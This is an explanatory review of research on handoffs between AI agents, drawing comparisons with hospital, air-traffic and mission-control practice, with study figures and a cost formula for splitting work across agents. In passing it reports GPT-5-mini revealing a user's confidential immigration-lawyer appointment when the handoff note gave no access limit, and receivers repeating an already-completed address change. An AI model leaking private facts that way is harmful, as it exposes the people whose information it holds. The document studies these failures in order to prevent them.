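Receivers given any account of the earlier work needed 20% to 59% fewer events and processed 42% to 63% less text over the whole run than receivers without one. Without an account, receivers had to work out why the files had changed and repeat tests that the sender had already run. These figures leave out the work of writing the notes. The savings persisted when KC and Budathoki repeated 40 of the handoffs three times, and the raw trace also saved effort when Gemma or Devstral had started the work.

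The gains in solved tasks were smaller. With notes, they were statistically significant only for Devstral, and much of that gain came from not breaking programs that already worked. In 61 of the 181 cases, the program already passed the official tests when the work was interrupted. Devstral kept it working in 77% of these cases with only the files, 93% with a structured note and 98% with a summary. These cases account for 10 of the 19 extra successes with structured notes and 13 of the 17 with summaries. Showing what is already done can therefore help as much as guiding the remaining work.

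Structured notes had no consistent advantage over free summaries. They did slightly worse with two models and slightly better with the third, but the differences could be due to chance. In one task, only the receiver with the structured note succeeded, because the note identified the bug, the relevant test and what was still uncertain about the partial fix. In another, the structured note left the test status unclear and its receiver failed, while the receivers given the summary or the raw trace succeeded.

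With every model, receivers solved the most tasks when given the raw trace. But the trace added about 80,000 characters to the receiver's first prompt, whereas a note of either kind added fewer than 3,000. On a job of several days, the trace could become too long for the receiver's context.

### When structure or history makes more difference

Another experiment found a clearer benefit from structure. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 continue 739 invented tasks, such as a customer's order whose address another agent had already changed. The model met every requirement in 52.1% of tasks with a structured note and in 42.8% with a prose summary limited to the same length. The advantage shrank but remained when Li and colleagues excluded summaries that had been cut off to fit the limit.

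Li and colleagues largely scored whether the receiver could report the state of the work, and a note organised by state nearly gives the receiver the answer. But KC and Budathoki scored whether the program worked, and their receivers could inspect the files when a note was unclear. Structure may therefore matter more when the receiver has only the note.

The right amount of history also depends on who wrote it. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched between a weak and a strong model halfway through programming tasks. The pairs were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol. The receiving model always kept the edited files. The percentages are the share of the strong model's advantage over the weak one that each pair achieved, so 0% matches the weak model alone and 100% matches the strong one alone.

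| What the receiver got besides the files | Weak to strong, Claude | Weak to strong, GPT | Strong to weak, Claude | Strong to weak, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full history | 47% | 36% | 50% | 79% |
| A summary by the sender | 60% | 40% | 56% | 72% |
| A summary by the receiver | 49% | 40% | 42% | 75% |
| Nothing | 64% | 84% | 28% | 53% |

A weak model did better when it could see how the strong one had approached the problem, but a strong model did best without the weak one's history, perhaps because it otherwise repeated the same mistakes. KC and Budathoki's models were closer in size, which may be why all of them benefited from the history. These results are a problem for a standard note, because even a perfectly organised account can do harm if the sender misunderstood the task. None of the summaries used fixed fields, so a strong receiver might still benefit from a weak sender's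 facts without its reasoning.

### A system built around fixed formats

*MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes a system built around handoffs that follow a schema, a fixed description of what each file must contain. The system runs engineering simulations, such as calculating how a metal bracket bends under a load. One agent asks the engineer questions until the request is complete, then writes a specification. A second agent turns the specification into a plan, and a third builds the simulation step by step.

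Each step in the plan has an objective, an approach, and a way to verify the result. The third agent never receives the specification, so the plan has to contain everything it needs. The agent also starts with a fresh context whenever it moves on to writing, checking or repairing a step. This context contains the current step of the plan, a list of what the simulation contains so far, and the location of the earlier records. Software produces the list from the simulation file, so it doesn't depend on an agent's memory or judgement. The agent can also look up why earlier attempts failed, to avoid repeating them.

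Lei and colleagues ran six standard engineering problems three times each, and 16 of the 18 runs came within 10% of the reference answer. The agent began each fresh context with about 11,000 tokens, and its context never exceeded 55,000, even in a run with 1,144 calls to the model.

The format didn't prevent every failure. In one failed run, two steps used different units. Each step was fine by itself, and the mismatch became apparent only when the simulation was nearly complete. In the other failed run, the answer had the right size but the wrong sign, and no check caught it. In two further cases, a later step needed a detail that the plan had left out, but the agent repaired both.

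Like the I-PASS study, these results don't show how much of the success is due to the standard formats. MarkovSim combines fixed formats with fresh contexts, checks after every step, and reviews by a second, stronger model in the role of the engineer, which issued 27 correction requests. Lei and colleagues did not run the system without the formats.

### What to put in an agent's note

Some evidence concerns individual fields of the note. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied limits on who may see a fact, which are easy to lose. In a typical case, an agent learns that someone can't attend a meeting because of an appointment with an immigration lawyer, and that only the scheduler may know the reason.

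When the note was capped at 25 words, models kept nearly all the facts needed for the task but dropped many of these limits. On a scale from 0 (all lost) to 1 (all kept word for word), the limits scored 0.69 with GPT-5-mini and below 0.6 with two other models, while the facts scored at least 0.97.

The wording of the note strongly affected how often GPT-5-mini revealed the private fact. It did so in 44 of 48 reports when the note gave no limit, in 35 when it said "use discretion", and in two when it clearly stated that the fact was confidential. When the researchers attached a correct list of permitted readers to each fact, there were no leaks, but when they reversed the lists, there were 44. A field for permitted readers therefore protects private facts only if the list is correct, and in this test the researchers supplied the correct lists.

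A field for the sender's confidence looks less useful. *LDP* (2026), which proposes a standard for messages between agents, found that accurate information about a contribution's source and reliability made little difference to the final decision. When one agent's message gave an unjustified confidence of 99%, the decision was worse than with no such information. It seems safer to name the test the sender ran and its result, since the receiver can repeat the test.

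The note probably doesn't need a special data format, since the strong model in Zeng's relay chains did well with both JSON and prose. *Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments* (2026) compared formats on five small examples. Free prose lost exact numbers and prohibitions, but well-organised prose kept every requirement and was shorter than JSON. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a plain template with separate sections also preserved more of the limits than a schema did.

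The sample note below continues the example of the company with duplicate orders. One agent has cleaned the data, and another will finish the revenue report and send a summary to a supplier.

| Field | Sample entry | Evidence from agents |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | "Calculate October revenue by region and send the supplier a one-page summary." | Analogy only, with the I-PASS patient summary. KC and Budathoki gave the request to every receiver, so they did not test its value. |
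| Status | Unfinished. One test fails and one approval is missing. | Analogy only, with illness severity. |
| Owner | You are now responsible for the whole task, including the approval. If you can't finish by Friday, tell the finance agent. | Indirect. Agents at a simulated clinic did better when told to complete urgent bookings themselves, but their other instructions changed too. |
| Work completed | I removed 400 duplicates. Use `orders_clean.csv`, version 3, with 9,600 rows. | With structured notes, the receivers tested by Li and colleagues reported completed actions correctly 87% of the time, compared with 77% when they saw only the recent transcript. The version number rests on analogy only. |
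| Latest test | `test_revenue.py` fails because the program subtracts refunds twice. | Suggestive. An unclear test status may explain one of the failures in KC and Budathoki. |
| Open questions | 31 orders have no region. I don't know why. | Analogy only, with flight controllers. Liu found no benefit from asking for unexplained observations. |
| Blocker | Do not send the summary until the security team approves it. You may finish the calculation and ask for approval. | Strong in synthetic tasks. Restoring the stop status was enough to prevent forbidden actions in the experiments by Sun and colleagues. |
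| Permitted readers | Only the finance team may see customer names. Leave them out of the summary. | Strong in synthetic tasks, if the entry is correct (Wang and colleagues). |
| Next steps and contingency plans | Correct the refunds and run the test again. If revenue comes out below $450,000, ask the finance agent before you continue. | Analogy only, with the I-PASS headings. |
| Full record | All commands and results are in `logs/october`. | Partial. Liu's agents did better with the full record than with a note, but they received it automatically and did not have to look it up. |

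The receiver may not act on a field, even one with good evidence behind it. Li and colleagues looked at 114 runs in which a structured note recorded that an address change was complete. In two of them, the receiver changed the address again. For actions that would do harm if repeated, such as a payment, the software should also refuse the second attempt.

No experiment has tested this note as a whole. Researchers could test its fields by removing one at a time, as Sun and colleagues did with the parts of a blocker. Until then, a builder could reasonably start with the blocker, the permitted readers and the completed work, and add other fields when leaving them out causes problems.

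If a field doesn't apply, the sender should say so. The example in KC and Budathoki's paper has "none observed" beside one heading. If that entry were blank, the receiver couldn't tell whether the sender had found nothing or forgotten to look.

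## Questions, read-back and independent checks by the receiver

If a heading in a note is blank, the receiver can ask the sender, provided the sender is still available. The receiver can also repeat the main points for the sender to correct, or check the work independently of the note. I-PASS includes questions and repetition under its last heading, but the hospital studies tested the whole programme at once. Air traffic control provides clearer evidence on repetition because researchers can listen to recordings of it.

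### How read-back works

Suppose a controller tells a pilot to fly a heading (compass direction) of 310 degrees and slow to 210 knots. The pilot repeats both numbers and the aircraft's call sign. The controller compares them with the instruction and corrects any mistake, and the pilot repeats the corrected version. This is called closed-loop communication, because the sender hears the message back before anyone relies on it.

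*An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) describes a pilot who swapped the assigned speed and heading, reading back "three ten on the speed, two ten on the heading". The controller didn't notice. Researchers call the pilot's mistake a read-back error and the controller's failure to correct it a hear-back error.

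Read-back also lets controllers notice their own slips, but only if they compare what they hear with what they meant. A controller who says "left" but means "right" will hear "left" accurately repeated. A correct read-back doesn't guarantee the right action either. One pilot on the tapes repeated a radio frequency correctly and then dialled in a different one.

### How many errors controllers catch

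Kim Cardosi analysed about 48 hours of American radio traffic in each of three studies. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (1993) covered aircraft flying between airports. *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (1994) covered mainly take-offs and landings, and the 1996 study covered the airspace around airports.

| Recordings | Instructions | Read-back errors | Errors the controller missed |
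|---|---|---|---|
| Between airports | 3,576 | 27 | 3 (11%) |
| Airport towers | 8,444 | 19 | 7 (37%) |
| Airspace around airports | 9,409 | 81 | 32 (40%) |

Controllers therefore caught about two thirds of the errors, which left roughly one uncorrected error in every 500 instructions. In a later study, 6% of read-backs contained errors, and controllers missed 92% of those errors. But *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) notes that differences in method may explain the gap between the studies.

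In the airspace around airports, pilots made errors in 0.7% of read-backs when the instruction contained one piece of information and in 3.6% when it contained five. The rate was lower for even longer instructions, possibly because some of these follow a pattern that pilots know. Controllers caught 79% of the errors about altitude but only 45% of those about headings. Cardosi and colleagues suggest that controllers notice a wrong altitude more easily because they assign the same altitudes all the time.

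The tapes don't show how many accidents read-back prevents, because there are no comparable tapes without it. Some pilots also repeat what they think they heard and hope the controller will correct them. Without read-back, they might listen more carefully or ask more questions.

Most missed errors do no harm. Chen and colleagues estimate one runway incursion (an aircraft on a runway without permission) for every 163,000 hear-back errors. They assumed one read-back error per hour on every tower frequency, day and night. Cardosi's tower tapes had only 19 read-back errors in about 48 hours, so the real risk per error is probably higher.

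The medical evidence is more limited. In 2004, Joan Barenfanger and colleagues reported on 822 phone calls in which hospital laboratories asked the listener to repeat a test result. The repetition revealed problems in 29 calls (3.5%) and took about 13 seconds per call. In 2014, Boyd and colleagues found that clinicians in simulated emergencies were more likely to know a piece of information later if they had repeated it aloud, but those who repeated it may already have been paying more attention.

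### What people do in high-risk handoffs

Read-back is routine in radio traffic, but it may be rare when one worker replaces another. Patterson and colleagues looked for 21 handoff strategies in field notes from NASA's mission control, two Canadian nuclear power plants, an American railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre in Toronto. They found all but two in at least one setting. The exceptions were read-back and covering the topics in the same order every time, both of which hospitals now teach.

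In all four settings, outgoing workers briefed their replacements face to face and answered questions, and the replacements checked the current state of the system themselves. Both put off other work until the briefing was over. They also made it obvious who was in charge. At the nuclear plants, the replacement took the outgoing operator's seat, and an ambulance dispatcher said it was "almost insulting" to plug in a headset before the other person had finished.

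Workers in all four settings sometimes delayed the handoff to finish something critical. One delay at mission control lasted several hours because nobody had yet worked out what was wrong with a power unit. At mission control and the ambulance centre, colleagues overheard each other's briefings and could spot misunderstandings.

These observations can't show which strategies prevent errors, because Patterson and colleagues did not measure the strategies' effects and had no comparison group of workplaces with worse safety records. The observers had taken their notes for other studies, so they could have missed an occasional read-back. Even if read-back really was absent, that wouldn't show it is useless. A shift briefing is too long to repeat in full, unlike an instruction to a pilot, and the questions and answers in a conversation already show some of what the receiver has understood.

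### How often hospital receivers ask

The Joint Commission requires American hospitals to give staff a chance to ask questions during handoffs, but staff don't always use it. *The importance of the verbal shift handover report* (Randell, Wilson and Woodward, 2011) reports that some researchers observed handoffs that were real conversations, while others found that receivers seldom asked anything.

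Saleem and Kadi (2022) surveyed 118 residents for *Patient handoffs among general surgery residents in Saudi Arabia*, though many skipped some questions. Only 14% said they always used read-back, and 27% said they used it rarely or never. Fewer than a third said they always had an opportunity for questions and answers. Of the residents who gave reasons for incomplete handoffs that had led to minor harm, 56% named the lack of such an opportunity. These are self-reports, so they don't measure how often a question would have prevented the harm.

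How a hospital organises a handoff can encourage questions. Randell and colleagues describe a ward that projected the junior doctors' handwritten summary onto a wall. The doctors' colleagues seemed to ask more questions, including about written items the speaker had skipped. The junior doctors were less comfortable with the projection because senior staff could now scrutinise their work.

On some wards, the outgoing nurse records the handoff on tape, so the receiver can't ask anything. Patterson and colleagues suggest adding a short meeting at which the outgoing nurse passes on a phone or pager. The receiver could then ask questions, and it would be clear who is now responsible.

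### When a newcomer sees the mistake

Simulated emergencies at nuclear power plants provide some of the strongest evidence that outsiders can catch errors a team misses. In 1984 David Woods analysed 99 simulations with 23 experienced crews. The crews noticed about half of their mistakes in carrying out actions but none of their mistaken diagnoses, which were discovered only when someone from outside the crew looked at the situation. The crews had stuck to their first explanation even as contrary evidence built up.

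An incoming worker can bring an outsider's view. Randell and colleagues cite a study of shift changes in which newcomers helped identify problems. Patterson and colleagues report that incoming controllers at mission control also checked for mistakes, but do not say whether the controllers found any.

The benefit may depend on when the newcomer hears the sender's explanation. Like Hatala's doctors, who were given misleading patient histories, a night nurse who hears "it's just a drug reaction" before looking at the chart may be swayed by it. Looking at the chart first would help the nurse judge independently, but it would take some extra time.

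### A third party that asks the questions

A third party can also do the checking. Engineers are developing software that listens to radio traffic and compares each instruction with the pilot's read-back. In an example from *SCOPE* (2026), a language model flagged that a pilot had read back heading 330 as 30, an error that a simpler program had missed. It also correctly accepted another read-back despite different wording. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (2023) mentions a system that detected 81% of read-back errors in real recordings.

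False alarms are a serious problem for such a system because errors are rare. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 read-backs are wrong, and the software catches 81% of those but also flags 5% of the correct ones. It would raise about 50 false alarms for every 8 errors it caught, and controllers might soon ignore it.

Agents' messages contain more varied errors, but a module that questions them has a similar problem. AgentAsk, by Lin and colleagues, uses a small language model that reads each message along with the task and the recent exchange, then decides whether to ask about it. If so, it picks an agent and writes one short question. After the reply, it can ask again or let the message through.

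In a problem about a 120-page book, AgentAsk asks whether "one quarter" refers to the pages left after Monday, and the sender corrects its answer.

Lin and colleagues trained the module in two stages. First, a stronger model went through logged messages and labelled each with an error type (or "none"), the agent to ask and a suitable question. AgentAsk learned to imitate these labels. Imitation alone doesn't teach a model when a question is worth its cost, so they continued with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different actions and receives a score for each. In simplified notation, the score for a message is

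score = a·E − b·max(c − 1, 0) + f.

E is 1 if one question was enough, −1 if AgentAsk needed another, and 0 if it didn't ask. The counter c is the number of questions it has asked recently, and f is a small bonus for using the right format. If a is 1, b is 0.5 and we ignore f, a successful question scores 1 if it is the only recent one and 0 if it is the third. AgentAsk also gets credit when the team's final answer is correct, and this credit gains weight during training. The credit matters because E measures only whether another question seemed necessary, not whether the reply was right.

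### How much the questions help

Lin and colleagues added AgentAsk to four existing frameworks for agent teams. The agents all used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four frameworks:

| Benchmark | One agent | Team | Team with AgentAsk | Team with GPT-5 asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.5 | 92.4 | 94.5 | 95.4 |
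| MATH (competition mathematics) | 49.2 | 51.2 | 55.3 | 56.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 89.7 | 91.3 | 93.7 | 94.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 79.6 | 82.4 | 86.4 | 87.9 |
| MBPP (programming) | 71.4 | 79.2 | 83.5 | 84.9 |
| Average | 75.9 | 79.3 | 82.7 | 83.9 |

AgentAsk improved the average by 3.4 percentage points, preventing about one in six of the teams' failures. The gain was modest but fairly consistent. When Lin and colleagues repeated the tests with different settings, the average gain was between 2.6 and 3.3 points, depending on the framework. Only one of the 20 individual results was worse than without AgentAsk, and the difference was slight.

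The paper's summary combines results from different setups when it reports a gain of up to 4.69% with less than 10% extra cost and delay. The 4.69-point gain came from using GPT-5 to ask the questions in one of the frameworks, which added about 28% to the running time and 31% to the cost. AgentAsk's own best average gain was 3.45 points. Its extra cost stayed below 10%, but the added delay exceeded 10% in 5 of the 15 combinations of framework and benchmark with detailed timings, reaching 19% in one.

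The gain also depended heavily on which model asked the questions. These averages cover the three frameworks for which Lin and colleagues give full results:

| Model that asks | Gain in percentage points | Extra time | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.6 | 31% | 34% |
| GPT-4o mini, the same model as the agents | 1.0 | 18% | 16% |
| Qwen-3-4B after imitation only | 0.4 | 5% | 5% |
| Qwen-3-4B after both stages (AgentAsk) | 3.4 | 9% | 6% |
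| Llama-3.2-3B after both stages | 0.5 | 5% | 5% |

Most of AgentAsk's gain comes from reinforcement learning, but the same training improved a Llama model of similar size only slightly. A builder who trains a different model therefore can't count on a 3.4-point gain.

The penalty for repeated questions seems to help. Removing it from the full training lowered AgentAsk's score on MBPP in one framework from 83.6% to 81.3% and raised the extra delay from 3% to 18%. When the training rewarded only correct final answers, the score was 79.7%, barely above the 79.0% without AgentAsk. Another comparison in the paper looks unreliable, because all 20 scores for a rival training method are identical to those of the teams that asked no questions.

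When AgentAsk asked about an error, one question was enough for 82.5% of data gaps and 75.4% of corrupted results, compared with 58.3% of referential drift cases and 49.5% of capability gaps. Answering a question can easily supply a missing detail, but it can't give an agent a skill it lacks.

Part of the gain may come from checking the sender's reasoning rather than from asking. AgentAsk does both, since its question about "one quarter" already suggests the correct reading. GPT-5 could have solved most of these problems by itself. Lin and colleagues did not test having the same model check only the final answer, so the results don't show that the handoff is the best place for a check.

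AgentAsk also differs from read-back in that it checks the message for faults but doesn't require the receiver to show what it understood. If the receiver misreads a message that seems clear, the check won't catch the mistake.

### Whether agents ask on their own

A separate module would be less useful if agents asked good questions unprompted. Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested this in 2025 by removing important details from programming tasks. The agents could question a simulated user who had the full description. Their main difficulty was telling incomplete requests from complete ones. When they did ask, they solved up to 74% more tasks than they did without asking.

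Newer models may be better at this. The experiment also used requests from a user, not notes from another agent. A receiver might trust a tidy note more than a vague request, and so ask fewer questions.

### Whether a fresh reviewer catches more

An agent that reviews its own work may not find many of its errors. Lin and colleagues tested a single-agent method called Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its answer and then revises it. Self-Refine averaged 75.4% across the five benchmarks, compared with 75.9% for answering once.

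In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Ken Tsui distinguished between two possible reasons for this. A model may not know that something is wrong, or it may know but fail to apply that knowledge to its own work. Tsui planted identical errors either in a model's own answer or in a message from the user. The 14 models tested failed, on average, to correct nearly two thirds of the errors in their own answers that they could correct in a user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this difference.

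The models were therefore often capable of finding the error. This is a good argument for giving the work to a fresh copy, which would receive the answer as someone else's. But Tsui studied planted errors and models that did not reason at length before answering, so the gap may be smaller for current agents, which often check their work as they go.

A fresh context can't remove a mistake that comes from the model itself. If a model learned a wrong tax rule or misunderstands a programming function, every copy has the same problem, and the reviewer will probably find the sender's error convincing. Suppose the sender makes 10 mistakes. If the reviewer's oversights are unrelated to those mistakes and it misses a fifth of them, 2 remain. If 5 of the 10 instead come from a false belief that both share, the reviewer misses all 5 and a fifth of the others, so 6 remain.

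Checking with a different model helps only partly. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even across companies.

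A reviewer can reduce the risk of repeating the sender's mistakes by gathering new evidence, such as by running the code or counting the rows in a table. The results don't depend on the model's assumptions, although a misunderstanding shared with the sender can still affect which test the reviewer chooses. Human newcomers have an advantage because their training and experience differ from the sender's, but two doctors from the same department may also share wrong assumptions.

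### The cost of asking, and when it is too late

Asking a question takes time, interrupts someone and is sometimes embarrassing. On a busy radio frequency, it also keeps other pilots waiting. Pilots still asked often. On the tapes from the airspace around airports, they asked controllers to repeat something 127 times, compared with 81 read-back errors.

An agent has no reputation to protect, and its question may cost only a few cents. But the sender may have to reprocess a long context to answer, and the receiver may have to wait. Small delays add up in a long relay chain. If only a human can answer and that person is asleep, the job may stop until morning unless the agent can work on something else.

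The biggest difference between human and agent handoffs is whether the receiver can question the sender afterward. A night nurse can phone the day nurse at home. If the software has shut down the sending agent and deleted its context, nobody is left who knows more than what is in the note. A new copy of the model might give a plausible answer to "why do 31 orders have no region?", but it would be guessing from the same note.

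If the software has saved the sender's context, it can restart the sender from that point to answer the receiver's questions. A hospital can't do this with a nurse who has forgotten the shift. The restarted agent still can't report anything it never looked at or anything that has changed since. The receiver could also search the saved record, as Liu's results suggest, but it would first have to detect that something was missing.

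It may be simplest to keep the sender available until the receiver has opened the files and explained what it plans to do, much as flight controllers' shifts overlap for an hour. Having a strong model repeat the note would prove little, because it can reproduce "use the updated table" perfectly without identifying the right table. A useful read-back would be "I will calculate the revenue from `orders_regions.csv`, which has 10,000 rows." The sender removed 400 duplicates, leaving 9,600 rows, so it can tell that the receiver has the wrong file.

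## When it is better not to hand over

Keeping the sender available makes a handoff safer, but sometimes the sender could carry on instead. A day nurse can stay another hour to see a blood result, and an agent can continue in the same context instead of writing a note for a new one. But the nurse gets more tired and the agent's context fills up. Whether carrying on is worth it depends on how much harm a handoff does, which hospitals have found hard to measure.

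### Where the 80% figure comes from

Articles about hospital handoffs often open with the claim that 80% of serious medical errors involve miscommunication during a handoff. The claim goes back at least to a press release from the Joint Commission Center for Transforming Healthcare (October 2010). The release calls the figure an estimate but names no study and describes no method. *Overcoming Miscommunication Among Caregivers* (Joint Commission, 2012) opens with the same estimate.

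Later papers made the estimate sound firmer, much as a tentative diagnosis comes to sound firmer when it passes from doctor to doctor. *Patient Handover in Emergency Trauma Situations* (Peer, O'Regan and colleagues, 2020) credited it to a Joint Commission "report". *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* (Huber, Moyano and Blondon, 2024) said that ineffective handoffs "are responsible for" 80% of serious errors, and its summary extended the figure to miscommunication of every kind.

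Similar numbers exist, but they measure other things. The Joint Commission collects reports of "sentinel events", in which a patient unexpectedly dies or suffers serious harm. Communication was the main root cause in 65% of those reported for 2006, according to *Investigating the Scope of Resident Patient Care Handoffs within Neurosurgery*, and in 82% for 2010, according to *The Impact of Nursing Characteristics and the Work Environment on Perceptions of Communication*. These figures cover all communication, not just handoffs. The Joint Commission's *Reducing Handoff Communication Failures and Inequities in Healthcare* (2024) estimates that 67% of communication errors, not of all medical errors, relate to handoffs.

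Other evidence points to a lower number. Clapper and Ching reviewed 42 studies of medical error and found that communication errors were common in only three, according to PSNet's *Debunking the myth that the majority of medical errors are attributed to communication* (2019). Doing the wrong thing, or failing to do the right one, was more common. Communication failures contributed to 30% of malpractice claims, according to an alert from the Joint Commission (2017), and 40% of communication-related claims involved a failed handoff, according to *Patient perspectives on surgical handover quality*. Together, these figures suggest that about 12% of malpractice claims involve a failed handoff. The percentages may come from different sets of claims, and most errors never lead to a claim, so this is only a rough guide to how many errors involve handoffs.

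Even if the 80% figure were correct, it would not show that handoffs cause errors. The 2010 press release also reports that about 37% of handoffs at ten hospitals were defective, meaning the receiver could not safely care for the patient. Suppose a patient stays for two days with two handoffs a day. If defects occur independently, the chance of at least one defective handoff is 1 − 0.63⁴, or 84%. A defective handoff would then precede most serious errors even if handoffs did no harm. To find out whether they do harm, researchers have to compare patients who had a handoff with similar patients who did not.

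### Handoffs in the middle of an operation

Some surgical patients have one anaesthetist for the whole operation and others have a replacement partway through, so researchers can compare the two groups. In 2018, Philip Jones and colleagues published a study in JAMA of 313,066 adults who had major surgery in Ontario between 2009 and 2015. A second anaesthetist took over completely for 5,941 of them. Within 30 days, 44% of these patients had died, returned to hospital or had a major complication, compared with 29% of the others.

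The two groups were very different to begin with. Operations with a handoff lasted 321 minutes on average and 42% were urgent, compared with 199 minutes and 28% for those without. Jones and colleagues weighted the patients so that the groups matched on length and urgency of surgery, age, existing illnesses and several other factors. This cut the difference in outcomes from 14.1 percentage points to 6.8.

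A trial can avoid the problem by assigning handoffs at random. Meersch, Weiss and colleagues (2022) did this at 12 German hospitals in the HandiCAP trial, reported in *Effect of intraoperative handovers of anesthesia care on mortality, readmission, or postoperative complications*. They enrolled patients with serious existing illnesses who were due for major surgery of at least two hours.

| | Jones and colleagues | HandiCAP |
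|---|---|---|
| Patients | 313,066 | 1,772 |
| What determined who had a handoff | Circumstances on the day | Chance |
| Death, readmission or serious complication with a handoff | 35.9%, after adjustment | 30% |
| The same without a handoff | 29.1%, after adjustment | 33% |
| Difference in percentage points (95% interval) | +6.8 (4.5 to 9.1) | −2.5 (−6.8 to 1.9) |

HandiCAP was much smaller, but its confidence interval still excludes an increase of 6.8 percentage points. Its patients did slightly better with a handoff, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

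The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that Jones and colleagues could not adjust for everything. Suppose a patient starts to bleed heavily an hour before the anaesthetist's shift ends. The operation runs late, a replacement takes over, and the patient later develops complications. The bleeding caused both the handoff and the complications. Adjusting for the length of surgery helps only partly, because a five-hour operation may have gone to plan or may have overrun by two hours. The Ontario records also did not include the time of the handoff, so nobody could check whether the trouble had started before it.

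The handoffs may also have been safer in Germany than in Ontario. The trial left out nights and weekends, Melanie Meersch explained in a talk summarised by Rethinking Clinical Trials. In Germany, a supervising anaesthetist also looks after three or four operating rooms and may know the patient when a colleague in the room hands over. In Ontario, one doctor typically cares for one patient directly. None of the German hospitals used a standard handoff protocol, according to ESAIC, the European society for anaesthesiology, but the researchers told staff what information to pass on.

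HandiCAP is therefore good evidence that planned daytime handoffs do little harm, and it casts doubt on the idea that handoffs caused most of the difference in Ontario. It is weaker evidence about hurried handoffs at night.

Other observational studies also point to a small effect. *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes* (Zou, Chen and Zhang, 2026) combines HandiCAP with 13 of these studies and reports that handoffs raise the risk of death or complications by 44%. This can't be a correct average, because 44% is also the highest adjusted result among the eight studies behind it, and six of the eight lie between an 11% reduction and a 9% increase. Heart surgery may be an exception. *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality Among Adults Undergoing Cardiac Surgery*, a non-randomised study of 102,156 patients in Ontario, found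 that the risk of death within 30 days was about 50% higher with a handoff.

### Longer shifts and fewer handoffs

Hospitals can reduce handoffs by making shifts longer, but this makes doctors more tired. Two large American trials tested this tradeoff after new rules limited shifts for doctors in training, with a 16-hour limit for those in their first year.

In the FIRST trial, published by Karl Bilimoria and colleagues in 2016, 117 surgical training programmes either followed all the standard limits on doctors' working hours or could ignore the limits on shift length and rest between shifts. Both groups stayed within an average of 80 hours a week. Doctors with flexible shifts were less likely to report handing off patients with active problems (32% against 46%) or leaving during an operation (7% against 13%). The rate of death or serious complications was almost the same, at 9.1% with flexible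 shifts and 9.0% with standard ones.

The iCOMPARE trial did the same with 63 programmes in internal medicine. Jeffrey Silber and colleagues reported in 2019 that the share of patients who died within 30 days fell from 12.6% to 12.5% in the flexible programmes and from 12.7% to 12.2% in the standard ones. Flexible shifts met the trial's test for being no worse, which allowed a difference of up to one percentage point. The results don't rule out a difference of 0.9 points, or nine more deaths per thousand patients.

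Neither trial shows that handoffs or fatigue are harmless. Longer shifts may have prevented some handoff errors and caused about as many errors through tiredness, or both effects may have been small. It is also hard to change only the length of shifts. In a third trial, Christopher Landrigan and colleagues (2020) found that doctors in children's intensive care units made serious errors more often with shorter shifts. But on the shorter schedule doctors also had an average of 8.8 patients each instead of 6.7, and the difference in errors disappeared when the researchers adjusted for this.

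### The same choice for an agent

As an agent works, its context grows, which can make it less accurate. Handing off to another agent shortens the context but may lose information. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) puts both effects into one formula. It defines "handoff tax" as the harm from passing a summary between agents based on the same model, whereas Ganz and colleagues use the term for the penalty of switching models.

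Suppose a job has L steps and succeeds only if every step does. If a step fails with probability ε, Anchan and Sen define its cost as

g = −ln(1 − ε).

For small risks, g is nearly the same as ε, so a 2% risk gives a g of about 0.02. The logarithm is convenient because the g values of independent steps add up. If their sum is G, the whole job succeeds with probability e^(−G).

Their example is an agent that works through a ledger, one transaction at a time. The task description takes up 1,000 tokens and each transaction adds 400. With c tokens in the context, a step costs 0.002 + 0.000005c. At transaction t the context holds 1,000 + 400t tokens, so the cost is

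g = 0.007 + 0.002t.

The risk of failure therefore rises from 0.9% at the first transaction to 4.6% at the twentieth. For a single agent with 20 transactions, the total is

G = 20 × 0.007 + 0.002 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 0.14 + 0.42 = 0.56,

and the chance of success is e^(−0.56), or 57%.

Now suppose that four agents do five transactions each. The first agent's steps cost 5 × 0.007 + 0.002 × 15 = 0.065. Each later agent also has a 300-token summary in its context, which raises the cost of its five steps to 0.0725. Each handoff costs another 0.02, roughly a 2% chance that the summary spoils the work. The total is

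G = 0.065 + 3 × (0.0725 + 0.02) = 0.3425,

and the chance of success rises to 71%.

If each handoff adds a risk of h instead of 0.02, the four agents do as well as the single agent when 0.065 + 3 × (0.0725 + h) = 0.56, which gives h = 0.0925. The four agents therefore lose their advantage once each summary has about a 9% chance of ruining the job.

More handoffs are not always better. The same formula, with h back at 0.02, gives these results:

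| Agents | Transactions per agent | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 57% |
| 2 | 10 | 67% |
| 4 | 5 | 71% |
| 5 | 4 | 71% |
| 10 | 2 | 67% |
| 20 | 1 | 56% |

For long jobs in which the cost rises steadily with the context, Anchan and Sen derive the best number of steps per agent:

m ≈ √(2h / λk).

Here k is the number of tokens each step adds, and λ is how much each context token adds to the cost of a step. In the ledger, λk is 0.002, so m is about 4.5. If handoffs become four times as costly, each agent should do twice as many steps before handing off.

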